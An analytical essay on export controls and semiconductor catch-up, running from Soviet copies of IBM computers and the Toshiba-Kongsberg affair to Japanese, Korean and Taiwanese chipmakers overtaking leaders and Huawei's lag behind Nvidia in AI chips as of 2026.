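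Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western ones did. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had several families of computers, including Minsk, Ural and Razdan. Its BESM-6 came close to the Western state of the art, according to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing. But Soviet industry couldn't make enough computers, and a program written for one family generally wouldn't run on another.

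In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a range of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. The Soviet Union announced its own range, called Ryad, in 1967, and by 1969 the Soviets and their East European allies had decided to base Ryad on IBM's design. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980), they probably did so because copying looked much safer than inventing something. IBM's design was already a success, other Western manufacturers had adapted it, and it came with a large amount of software and documentation.

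The engineers mainly copied IBM's architecture, the set of instructions a program can use and the way the machine handles its data. They built it from different circuits, and no Ryad model was an exact replica of an IBM machine. The approach partly worked. The first models went into production in 1972, and an East German one ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* also credits copying the architecture with pushing Soviet industry towards common standards and better disks and tape drives.

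But copying IBM's computers saved less work than it seemed to. IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of software, depended on the timing of IBM's circuits, so it was practically useless on Soviet ones. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to reproduce IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The work was tedious, and managers struggled to motivate young programmers to do it.

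Copying from publications caused other problems. The largest early model, the ES-1050, used circuit boards with 12 layers, which Western journals had praised. American designers had since lost enthusiasm for such boards because each added layer lowered the yield, and they typically used no more than four layers in similar boards. The Soviet designers may not have known this. The ES-1050 also overheated, and some units barely functioned for long periods after they were installed.

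Production went worse than design. The plan was to have 35,000 Ryad computers running by 1980. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reported that in 1971–75 the bloc built only 10–15% of the number it had expected.

### How far behind the copies were

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the American lead by comparing the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

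| Technology | US lead in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes, including Ryad | 7–8 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 |

Both the first and second generations of Ryad computers arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they followed, close to the fixed calendar lag in Krugman's 1986 model. Copying let the Soviet bloc advance at IBM's pace but didn't narrow the gap. Comparing first delivery dates also understates the lag. The CIA would have added about four years for mainframes if it had counted quantity, quality and cost. Companies outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and Soviet output was probably 100 to 1,000 times smaller. This low volume made it harder to improve production, because a factory finds the causes of its defects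 by making a lot of chips.

Some people blame cloning for the lag, since it took engineers away from original work such as the BESM-6. They are partly right, because once the bloc depended on IBM's software, it had to stay compatible with whatever IBM did next. But Soviet engineers kept designing original computers, and these ran into trouble too. The Elbrus computers, which a Moscow institute developed in the 1970s and Soviet engineers reportedly wanted for missile defence, were meant to combine up to ten processors. Almost all the Elbrus machines that one of the CIA's sources knew of had only one. Even if the Soviet Union had never copied IBM, it would have had to build its own designs in the same factories.

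### Did the embargo cause the lag?

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, put most of the blame on the Soviet system. Planners couldn't respond quickly to design changes, managers had little reason to take risks, and secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work. They argue that if an economy can't make good use of foreign technology, denying it more of that technology won't change much.

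A factory in Yerevan fits their argument well. In the mid-1970s a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete plant for making plated-wire memory, which stores data in wires coated with a magnetic film. The plant could make 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals. The Japanese company stopped making this kind of memory the year it handed over the plant.

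Computers that got past the export restrictions often went to the wrong place. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

Even so, access seems to have mattered in some fields. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study that compares CoCom with today's controls on China, reports this figure. It also cites Maurice Mountain, who ran the department's export controls and estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. Both figures come from officials who had a reason to think controls were important, so they may be too high. But if stolen and smuggled equipment did halve the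 lead, a tighter embargo would have preserved more of it.

A few years can matter a great deal in a fast-moving field. If performance improves by 35% a year, lengthening a lag from two years to five nearly triples the performance gap. But the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival throughout, partly because it gave military projects first claim on its scarce computers.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the allies

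In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling equipment, in breach of CoCom's rules. A Leningrad shipyard used the equipment to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. Smugglers usually routed goods through a third country, but this equipment was shipped directly. The Norwegian trade ministry recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom didn't control. The suppliers updated the software on site until 1984.

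Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar machines. Any embargo with several suppliers has this basic weakness, because a company that obeys the rules loses the sale, and the follower still gets the machine if a competitor sells it.

American investigators uncovered the sale in 1987. Washington imposed sanctions on both suppliers, though it had let most other violations pass. Galeev and Sastry suspect that American anxiety about Japanese competition partly explains the harsh response.

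The allies also disagreed about what CoCom was for. European governments wanted to keep military technology from Moscow while trading in everything else. Washington sometimes tightened controls to punish Soviet behaviour, such as the trial of a dissident, and eased them to reward cooperation. It also tried to control what foreign companies did with American goods after buying them, which no other member did. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers that were sold in shops.

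CoCom resembles the present controls more closely than Britain's laws do, because the frontier in computing was moving quickly and the leader needed its allies to cooperate. The leader now benefits from having fewer suppliers to control. Several countries could make good milling machines, but a ban on EUV machines needs only one company and the Dutch government to comply. Other chipmaking tools have more suppliers, so an allied company could easily sell them in breach of the controls, as Toshiba's subsidiary did with milling machines.

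China is a very different follower from the Soviet Union. Soviet computers had almost no customers outside the bloc and were rarely traded between countries within it, while China has a huge home market and sells electronics around the world. Chinese firms have also hired experienced people from ASML and TSMC. Levin and colleagues think that China shares some of the Soviet Union's organisational problems, but *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds its firms much better at absorbing foreign technology and building on it. If so, an embargo could prevent more progress in China than it could in the Soviet Union, but any technology that leaked through would also help China more.

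### The supercomputer refusal of 2015

By 2015 American companies were supplying the processors for some of China's most powerful computers. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, had led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, since June 2013. It contained 48,000 of Intel's Xeon Phi processors, and its builders planned to upgrade it with newer ones. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added four Chinese supercomputing institutions to the Entity List, citing work related to nuclear weapons, then refused Intel a licence for the upgrade. The ban was easy to enforce because Intel was the only maker of the Xeon Phi and the customer needed tens of thousands of them at a single, well-known site.

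In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer in Wuxi. It ran the TOP500's test at 93 petaflops, or 93 thousand trillion calculations per second, compared with about 34 for Tianhe-2. Its 40,960 main processors were all SW26010s, a Chinese design. This could suggest that the refusal backfired by pushing China into making its own chip.

The dates don't support this. The SW26010 belongs to the Chinese ShenWei processor family, which began in about 2006. An earlier ShenWei chip powered Sunway BlueLight, a supercomputer in Jinan, in 2011. TaihuLight appeared only 16 months after the Entity List decision, which is very little time to design a new processor, manufacture more than 40,000 of them and build a working machine. The refusal may have brought the project more money or attention, but work on the chip had already begun.

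Tianhe-2 is a better test because it actually lost its supply of Intel chips. Its builders at the National University of Defense Technology replaced the Xeon Phi with their own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. They publicly described its design in July 2015, so work on it had probably also begun before the refusal. The upgraded machine didn't enter the ranking until June 2018, about three years later than originally planned, and it reached 61 petaflops. The refusal seems to have delayed one computer by a few years and guaranteed a Chinese chip a customer that might otherwise have kept buying from Intel.

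China's position in the ranking also made its chips look better than they were. The TOP500's test measures raw arithmetic speed, which was TaihuLight's strength. Another benchmark, HPCG, depends much more on moving data in and out of memory. On that test, TaihuLight reached only 0.37 petaflops in 2016, while the older Tianhe-2 reached 0.58. TPP and H100-equivalents also leave out memory.

Of the three cases, this one most resembles the present contest. The leader and the follower are the same, the technology is closely related, and the American government could enforce its decision. But a national supercomputer needs only a few tens of thousands of chips, so even a poor yield is tolerable. The state pays for it, and specialists can spend months rewriting programs to suit it. Huawei has to make far more chips, at a reasonable cost, for customers who want their existing software to work. The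 refusal also covered only finished processors, so it did nothing to stop China from buying the machines to make its own.

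## When have followers in chips overtaken the leader?

Followers in chipmaking have overtaken the leader in three well-known cases. Japanese firms passed American ones in memory chips in the early 1980s, South Korean firms passed the Japanese in the 1990s, and TSMC passed Intel in manufacturing processes around 2018. All three followers could buy the best machines on the market, but China can't, so these cases are an imperfect guide to its chances.

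### Catch-up cycles

Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, compared changes of leadership in six industries, from steel to wine. In their standard cycle, a latecomer enters an industry, often helped by low costs, and gains market share as it learns. It may then overtake the leader and later fall behind a newer challenger. Many latecomers, such as Ireland's software industry, never get past gradual catch-up.

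Followers usually need more than low costs and learning to overtake the leader. Lee and Malerba argue that they also need a "window of opportunity", which can come from a new technology, a change in demand or a change in government policy. A slump can be a window too, because it makes leaders cautious and equipment cheap. The outcome depends on how each side responds. Leaders often stay with the technology they have mastered, a pattern economists call the incumbent trap.

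A trap is much easier to recognise afterwards. Keeping the old technology can be sensible at the time, as in the model of Brezis and colleagues, and Lee and Malerba admit that a mistake can be hard to tell from a rational decision. Their account is therefore better at organising past cases than at predicting new ones.

### How Japan took the lead in memory chips

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, holds the data that a computer is working on. The HBM in AI chips is a stack of DRAM dies. *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) describes DRAMs as almost perfectly interchangeable, so buyers could easily switch to whichever supplier was cheaper or more reliable. Each generation of chips stored about four times as much as the one before. Capacity per chip rose from about a thousand bits in 1970 to about 16 million in 1991, or roughly 59% a year.

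At first, Japanese firms mastered each generation of chips just as the Americans moved on to the next. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, explains that they caught up by developing the 16K and 64K generations at the same time. Their 64K chip was ready in 1979, at about the same time as the American ones.

This coincided with the VLSI Project, a research programme that Japan's industry ministry, MITI, ran with five companies from 1976 to 1980. It cost about $330 million, of which the government paid 40%. The companies fiercely opposed MITI's plan for a joint laboratory and accepted it only to get the subsidies, according to Langlois and Steinmueller (1999). The companies' own laboratories received 80–85% of the budget. Much of the research concerned printing circuits with high-energy beams, which did not replace printing with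 light. Matsushita, which wasn't in the project, announced a chip that already met the project's original target.

Economists disagree about how much the VLSI project mattered. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) says that supporters of the American industry have "wholly exaggerated" MITI's role. Shin thinks the project gave firms a shared direction and that its emphasis on manufacturing methods worked. The National Academies' *Competing Programs* argues more broadly that no country, including the United States, had built a world-class chip industry without substantial government help. That may be true, but the VLSI subsidy came to only about $6 million a year per company, so it can't explain much by itself.

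The companies' own investment probably mattered more. From 1973 to 1978, Japanese chipmakers spent 17.8% of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 12% for American ones. Most of the Japanese firms were divisions of large electronics groups that could support them through a slump. They also made better chips. When Hewlett-Packard tested 16K DRAMs in 1980, chips from the best American firm had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one.

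American firms also made mistakes. They were slow to adopt larger wafers, which fits the incumbent trap, but they took more risk than Japanese firms on 64K chips. They chose radical new designs and ran into production problems, while Japanese firms scaled up a process they already understood.

The table's DRAM figures come from Irwin, and its figures for all chips come from the Los Angeles Times (1991) and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

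| Market | Year | American share | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAMs | 1978 | 70% | Under 30% |
| DRAMs | 1986 | 20% | About 75% |
| All chips | 1980 | 58% | About 25% |
| All chips | 1989 | 35% | 52% |
| All chips | 1993 | 43% | 40% |

The American industry later recovered mainly through microprocessors and other chips that are harder to design. By then most American firms had given up on DRAMs.

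### The agreement of 1986

All the American companies that sold DRAMs to others, except Texas Instruments and Micron, left the business during the slump of 1985, when the memory market shrank by 60%. American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. But Japanese firms were losing money too, and Irwin reports that three-quarters of the fall in American chipmakers' revenue came from weak demand.

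In 1986 Japan agreed to end dumping. In a secret letter, it also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, could raise export prices only by pressing companies to produce less, and it had no legal power to make them comply. In 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was breaking the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. The foreign share reached 20.2% at the end of 1992.

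The minimum prices mostly helped foreign chipmakers rather than the American ones they were meant to protect. Japanese producers reportedly earned $1.2 billion in 1988 from 1-megabit DRAMs alone, while American computer makers paid more for memory. The American firms that had left the market did not come back. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. High prices also helped South Korean firms, which the agreement didn't cover, recover their early investments.

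### How Samsung overtook Japan

Samsung announced in February 1983 that it would make DRAMs. It started with a design licensed from Micron for a few million dollars, according to *FAB*, a history of the industry, and had a working 64K chip by December. This cut its lag behind the United States and Japan from over ten years to about four, according to the Asia Business Daily's *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?*

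The South Korean government was sceptical. A state research institute argued that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income per head of over $10,000 and a home market that bought more than half of its output. South Korea met none of these conditions. As late as 1989 it exported about 90% of its chips and imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment. Samsung's memory business lost money for its first seven years and might have closed without support from the rest of the group.

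Samsung's share of the world memory market rose from almost nothing in 1984 to 5.6% in 1988 and 10.2% in 1993, according to Kim's *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (1997). By 1993 it was the largest producer. From 1987 to 1992 it invested about 40% of its chip revenue, roughly twice the industry average.

Samsung's move to 8-inch wafers shows why investing in a slump can pay off. The new equipment normally cost 1.4 times as much per wafer as 6-inch equipment, but each wafer yielded 1.8 times as much. Suppliers were short of orders and offered discounts, so Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much. Its equipment cost per unit of output fell to about two-thirds (1.2 / 1.8) of the 6-inch level, compared with 78% at full price.

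Samsung also had some luck. Memory cells no longer fitted on a flat surface, so firms had to either dig them into the silicon or stack them above it. The leading producers were evenly divided. Samsung chose stacking, while Toshiba and NEC chose digging, ran into yield problems and had to switch. Japanese firms were also investing in other kinds of chips because they rightly saw a risk that DRAMs would become a low-profit commodity, and this left Samsung an opening.

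South Korea passed Japan in DRAMs in 1998, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Another slump had begun in 1996, and Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Toshiba withdrew from the business over the next few years. Hitachi and NEC combined their DRAM operations in a new company, Elpida, which merged with Micron in 2013.

South Korea has led ever since, with SK Hynix passing Samsung in DRAM sales in 2025 thanks to HBM. Shin attributes the long lead partly to continued heavy investment. DRAMs also became less interchangeable, as the number of technical standards they had to meet rose from about ten in the early 1990s to about 330 for DDR2, a later type. The leading producer had more influence over these standards and could prepare for them earlier.

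### How TSMC passed Intel

Taiwan's chip industry grew out of a group of engineers who went to work for the American company RCA in the late 1970s, according to SemiWiki. TSMC started in 1987 under Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips, which also provided technology. For most of the next thirty years, TSMC's processes were well behind Intel's. Intel began selling chips with FinFETs, a three-dimensional transistor, in 2012, and TSMC's followed about three years later.

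Intel planned its next big advance, a 10-nanometre process, for about 2016. It tried to increase transistor density by a factor of 2.7 in a single step, using new materials and complicated multi-patterning on DUV machines. Yields were poor, and Intel didn't ship chips made with the process in large volumes until 2019. TSMC began mass production of a 7-nanometre process of similar density in 2018, after a series of smaller steps. In 2020 it moved to 5 nanometres with EUV machines. Intel had helped pay for the development of EUV, but didn't sell chips made with it until 2023.

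If Intel had kept to its schedule, it would still have been about two years ahead in 2018, so the timing of TSMC's lead was largely due to Intel's mistake. But other foundries had the same opportunity, and the American foundry GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process that year because of the cost. TSMC was ready partly because it had more than doubled its investment just after the financial crisis of 2008–09.

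Smartphones gave TSMC a large new source of demand. Intel had turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone, and Apple became TSMC's most important customer after 2014. Large orders from Apple and other designers paid for new factories and gave TSMC's engineers more production to learn from. In Lee and Malerba's terms, TSMC responded to a new kind of demand while Intel concentrated on personal computers and servers.

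### What the successful followers had in common

| | Japanese DRAM makers | Samsung | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | Imported, and increasingly Japanese | Almost all imported | Mostly imported |
| **Customers** | Japanese electronics firms, then American computer makers | Mostly foreign | Mostly American chip designers |
| **Patient capital** | Parent companies and banks | Samsung Group | Taiwanese state and Philips, later its own profits |
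| **Stable standard** | Interchangeable DRAMs | Interchangeable DRAMs | Customers' own designs |

TSMC fits the last condition least well, because customers must adapt each design to a particular process. But they can do this without changing how the chip works for users. In 2015 Apple bought the same iPhone processor from both TSMC and Samsung, and most people did not know which one their phone contained.

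These conditions do not guarantee success. European firms could buy the same tools, sell abroad and count on rich parent companies. In the 1980s Siemens and Philips started a joint memory programme worth five billion Deutschmarks. Langlois and Steinmueller report that it produced a commercial chip but that the companies' position then eroded. Shin found no comparable change of leadership in microprocessors up to 2015, and suggests that followers do better where success depends on investment and manufacturing than where it depends on difficult design.

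### Why China leads in solar panels but not in jet engines

China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and about three-quarters of its lithium-ion battery cells. Its solar firms bought complete production lines from Europe and the United States, and German subsidies created an export market for them. The home market mattered more for batteries. Chinese companies had learned to make small cells for phones, and from 2015 to 2019 the government effectively reserved subsidies for electric cars with batteries from approved domestic suppliers.

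Beginners could also sell both products before they had mastered making them. A slightly inefficient solar panel still produces electricity, so a buyer will take it at a discount. A company can earn money while it learns, and it learns quickly because it makes so many identical units.

Jet engines leave much less room for error. Their turbine blades have to spin for thousands of hours in gas hotter than the metal's melting point. Airlines won't buy an engine that might fail, even at a discount, and regulators wouldn't allow it. When China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023, it used engines from CFM, an American-French company.

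Lithography machines pose a similar problem, because a machine that often breaks down can stop an entire factory. But followers have overtaken leaders in lithography too. Japan's Nikon and Canon displaced American makers in the 1980s, and ASML passed them in the 2000s. ASML had German optics, American light sources and customers making the most advanced chips, who helped it find faults. A Chinese manufacturer of advanced machines has to replace many of those suppliers and can test its products only in Chinese factories.

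### Which group do AI chips resemble?

People who expect China to prevail point to its record in other industries and its size. It has a much larger home market than Japan or South Korea had, many more engineers and a government that can finance losses for a long time. Export controls also give Huawei customers who can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Experts have been wrong about this before. South Korea succeeded without the large population and home market for chips that China has. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was only "nanoseconds behind".

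Chris McGuire, a former US technology policy official, disputes this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview. McGuire accepts that China is very good at building its own version of foreign industries, but calls AI chips the hardest case because China can't buy the machines it needs to make them. Leading chips are also improving quickly while demand for computing power grows, so China has to catch up in quality and quantity at the same time. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, adds that China's rivals in solar panels and electric cars were weak or uninterested, whereas Nvidia and TSMC are attracting heavy investment. Neither Huang nor McGuire is neutral, since Huang has chips to sell to China and McGuire worked for the government that restricts those sales.

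The weaker half of McGuire's argument is that the frontier moves fast. DRAM capacity grew by 59% a year, and two followers still overtook the leader. They were able to because each new generation of equipment was for sale, sometimes at a discount. Rapid progress is a much bigger problem for a follower that must also invent its own tools, because the leader's tools keep improving too. Schneider's point about strong rivals also seems right. American DRAM makers and Intel both gave followers a chance to catch up, whereas TSMC is still investing heavily.

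AI chips have something in common with both groups. China seems able to compete in design. According to McGuire, Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip in 2019, when TSMC could still manufacture it. A slower chip is still useful, as a less efficient solar panel is, so Huawei can sell its chips while it improves them. Software is a bigger obstacle than any in solar panels, because customers who have written programs for CUDA can't switch suppliers as easily as DRAM buyers could.

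Manufacturing the processor is more like making a jet engine, and it limits how many good chips China can make no matter how well it does the other steps. Samsung had access to the world's best equipment and still took nine years to go from its first announcement to first place in DRAMs. Chinese chipmakers will probably need longer to overtake TSMC, unless TSMC stumbles as Intel did or progress at the frontier slows down.

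## How far behind is China in AI chips and compute?

In late 2026, Huawei's best AI chip is about four years behind Nvidia's in arithmetic speed and two or three years behind in memory speed. Huawei also makes far fewer chips, so its total output of computing power in 2026 is about one twenty-sixth of Nvidia's. China as a whole is not as far behind as Huawei, because it also has many American chips.

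### Chip against chip

The two versions of the Ascend 950 are designed for different work. The 950PR is mainly for processing the user's prompt, the first stage of answering, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT is for generating the answer and for training new models. It has faster memory than the 950PR, so it is the fairer comparison with Nvidia's best chips.

*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compared Chinese and Western chips in July 2025. The table combines its figures with newer ones from Epoch AI. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

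| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 2 | No hardware for it | 13.5 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 1 | 2 | About 5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Price | About $20,000 | $44,000 at launch | About $40,000 |

The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit precision and about five times as fast at 8-bit (taking its 8-bit rate as twice its 16-bit rate), but it has only twice the memory bandwidth. At these prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, while the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A buyer whose work depends mostly on memory bandwidth might therefore get as much for the money from Huawei.

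That tie depends on Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, since Huawei hasn't published one. If Huawei's chip cost $30,000, the B300 would lead on bandwidth per dollar too, by 50%.

Specifications also somewhat overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. On paper, its previous chip, the Ascend 910C, does 76% as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. In tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, it reached about 60% of the H100's performance.

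### Turning a performance gap into a calendar lag

A performance gap doesn't tell you how many years behind the follower is unless you also know how fast the leader improves. If the leader's chips become r times as fast each year, then:

lag = ln(gap) / ln(r)

This is the formula from Krugman's 1986 model, rearranged. If r is 1.6, the leader's chips are 1.6 times as fast after one year, 2.6 times after two, 4.1 times after three and 6.6 times after four. A 6.75-fold gap therefore corresponds to about four years (ln 6.75 / ln 1.6 = 4.06).

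The result depends heavily on r. In Blablová and Rahman's data, Nvidia's best chip went from 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2017 to 2,500 trillion in 2025, a 20-fold increase in eight years, or about 1.45-fold a year. At that rate, the same gap is five years.

It is safer to measure the lag by when the leader passed the follower's present level. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has about 5,000, and its H100, from 2022, has about 15,800, so Nvidia passed Huawei's present level four years ago. The lag is shorter in memory bandwidth. The 950DT has more bandwidth than the H100, and the first American chip in the data to exceed it is AMD's MI300X from 2023, followed by Nvidia's B200 in 2024.

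The performance ratio can grow while the lag stays the same. If Huawei repeats each of Nvidia's steps exactly four years later and Nvidia improves 1.6-fold a year, Nvidia's chips stay 6.6 times as fast as Huawei's. If Nvidia then starts doubling its performance every year, the ratio climbs to 16 over the next four years, even though Huawei hasn't slowed down and is still four years behind. By then, Nvidia has doubled its performance four times since it was at Huawei's level.

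Nvidia's Rubin chip, the successor to the B300, does about 35 petaflops at 4-bit precision, 2.6 times as much as the B300 and 17.5 times as much as the Ascend 950. A gap like this probably explains Epoch AI's forecast for 2027. Yet Epoch AI expects China's lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030.

The lag is more useful for estimating when Chinese companies will have chips as good as today's American ones. Military planners and competing companies usually care about what the two countries can do in the same year, and the ratio is better for comparing that.

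### Was the gap closing or widening?

Blablová and Rahman concluded in July 2025 that Chinese hardware was closing the gap. By their account, the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. A year later, Epoch AI, which had also published their article, put the gap at almost seven and said that it was growing. Most of the difference comes from a change in what was being compared:

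- Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's 910C at 16-bit precision: 2,250 / 752 = 3.0
- The B300 instead of the B200: 2,500 / 752 = 3.3
- The Ascend 950 instead of the 910C: 2,500 / 500 = 5.0
- 4-bit precision instead of 16-bit: 13,500 / 2,000 = 6.75

The third line assumes that the Ascend 950 does half as many operations per second at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit.

Nvidia's newer chip accounts for very little of the change. The largest part comes from Huawei, whose new chip, the Ascend 950, does about a third less arithmetic than its old one by this measure. McGuire pointed out this drop in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, when the Ascend 950 was still only planned, and took it as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips.

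That seems plausible. TSMC reportedly made many of the processor dies in the 910C, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Some of the progress that Blablová and Rahman saw in Chinese hardware was therefore progress in Taiwanese manufacturing. But the 950 also improves on the 910C by adding hardware for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers (a format that covers both very large and very small values). A model running at 4-bit precision on the 950 could therefore run up to 2.7 times as fast as it would at 16-bit precision on the 910C.

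The trend also depends on the starting year. In 2019, Huawei's Ascend 910A was on paper twice as fast as Nvidia's V100. Nvidia then led Huawei by a factor of 1.2 in 2020, 2.6 in 2022 and 3.0 in 2024. The gap has therefore closed if the comparison starts in 2018, before the 910A, but widened if it starts in 2019. Starting in 2019 gives a better picture of Huawei's present position, because the US government cut the company off from TSMC in 2020.

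The evidence that the gap is closing is strongest for memory bandwidth. From 2017 to 2025, it grew by about 24% a year in Chinese chips and 13% a year in others. Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C, and Nvidia's newer B300 has twice the bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT.

### Huawei's roadmap

In his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (September 2025), Eric Xu promised a new generation of Huawei's Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the one before. A year later, the company brought two launches forward and added another generation.

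| Chip | Launch date given in 2025 | Launch date given in 2026 | 4-bit petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Late 2027 | Early 2027 | 4 |
| Ascend 960PR | Late 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | Probably 8 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 2028 | 8 |
| Ascend 980 | None | 2029 | Not yet published |

The new dates come from AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) and ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). The figure for the 960PR is inferred from Huawei's earlier promise of 4 petaflops and the report in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) that the chip's 4-bit performance is double what people expected.

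These changes make a seventeenfold gap in 2027 less likely. McGuire forecast a gap of that size for the second half of the year, and Epoch AI published its own forecast before Huawei announced the new dates. If Rubin is still Nvidia's best chip when the 960DT arrives, the gap in 4-bit performance will be about ninefold (35 / 4). The 960PR could reduce it to about fourfold. Nvidia's largest racks for Rubin's successor have also reportedly been delayed to 2028.

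The lag would change much less. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026) gives the 960DT's 8-bit performance as 2 petaflops, so it would match the H100 between four and five years after the H100 came out. Its memory is more impressive and will move 9.6 terabytes per second, according to *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026), faster than the B300 but less than half of Rubin's 22.

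Huawei's announcement of an earlier launch, which ABC News presented as a sign that the gap was narrowing, doesn't mean that the company can make more chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes Huawei's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". Days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had postponed global sales of its AI chips.

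For the 2030s, Huawei is relying on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on top of another. The company says this fits 54% more transistors into the same area of its 2026 phone chip. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip, which will use much denser circuits.

Stacking two dies is also much harder when they are large, because both have to work. At the flaw density in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, about half of two-die stacks would work if the dies were the size of phone chips, but little more than 1% would if they were as large as the biggest AI processors.

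### Bigger systems

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips and does about 300 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, while an Nvidia rack with 72 B300s does 180. Huawei therefore gets about 1.7 times the arithmetic from 5.3 times as many chips.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD contains up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Xu said that it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the rack that Nvidia planned for 2026, and 56.8 times as many chips. The second figure is based on counting each of Nvidia's two-die chips as two. If Nvidia's chips are counted the way Huawei counts its own, the rack has 72, and the pod has 114 times as many. The pod fills 160 cabinets, while seven of the Nvidia racks would have slightly more computing power.

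Xu predicted that Huawei's Atlas 950 would remain the most powerful system of its kind for years, but he compared it only with Nvidia's systems. Google can link 9,216 of its TPUv7 chips. Each is equivalent to 2.3 H100s, so together they provide the computing power of about 21,000 H100s, five times as much as the Atlas 950.

The number of chips is also a poor measure of how well they work together. Each chip in Nvidia's current rack can always send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others. Each Huawei chip can send about 1 terabyte per second into its pod's network. But the pod has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack, and data going from one group to another has to share its path with other data. Huawei doesn't publish the figures outsiders would need to judge how serious this limit is.

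Such a system is well suited to many recent models, which consist of numerous small networks called "experts". Only a few experts handle any given word. When the experts are spread over thousands of chips, each chip has fewer to hold and run, and the chips exchange short messages, so a slower connection matters less. Epoch AI thinks good software could make Huawei competitive here, but there isn't yet enough evidence from real use to tell.

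Huawei itself says large clusters deliver far less computing power than their chips could in total. According to 李, the company claims its new networking raises the share of arithmetic capacity that does useful work in a cluster of 100,000 chips from 20% to 35%. If so, the same chips would do 75% more useful work, but nearly two-thirds of their capacity would still go unused.

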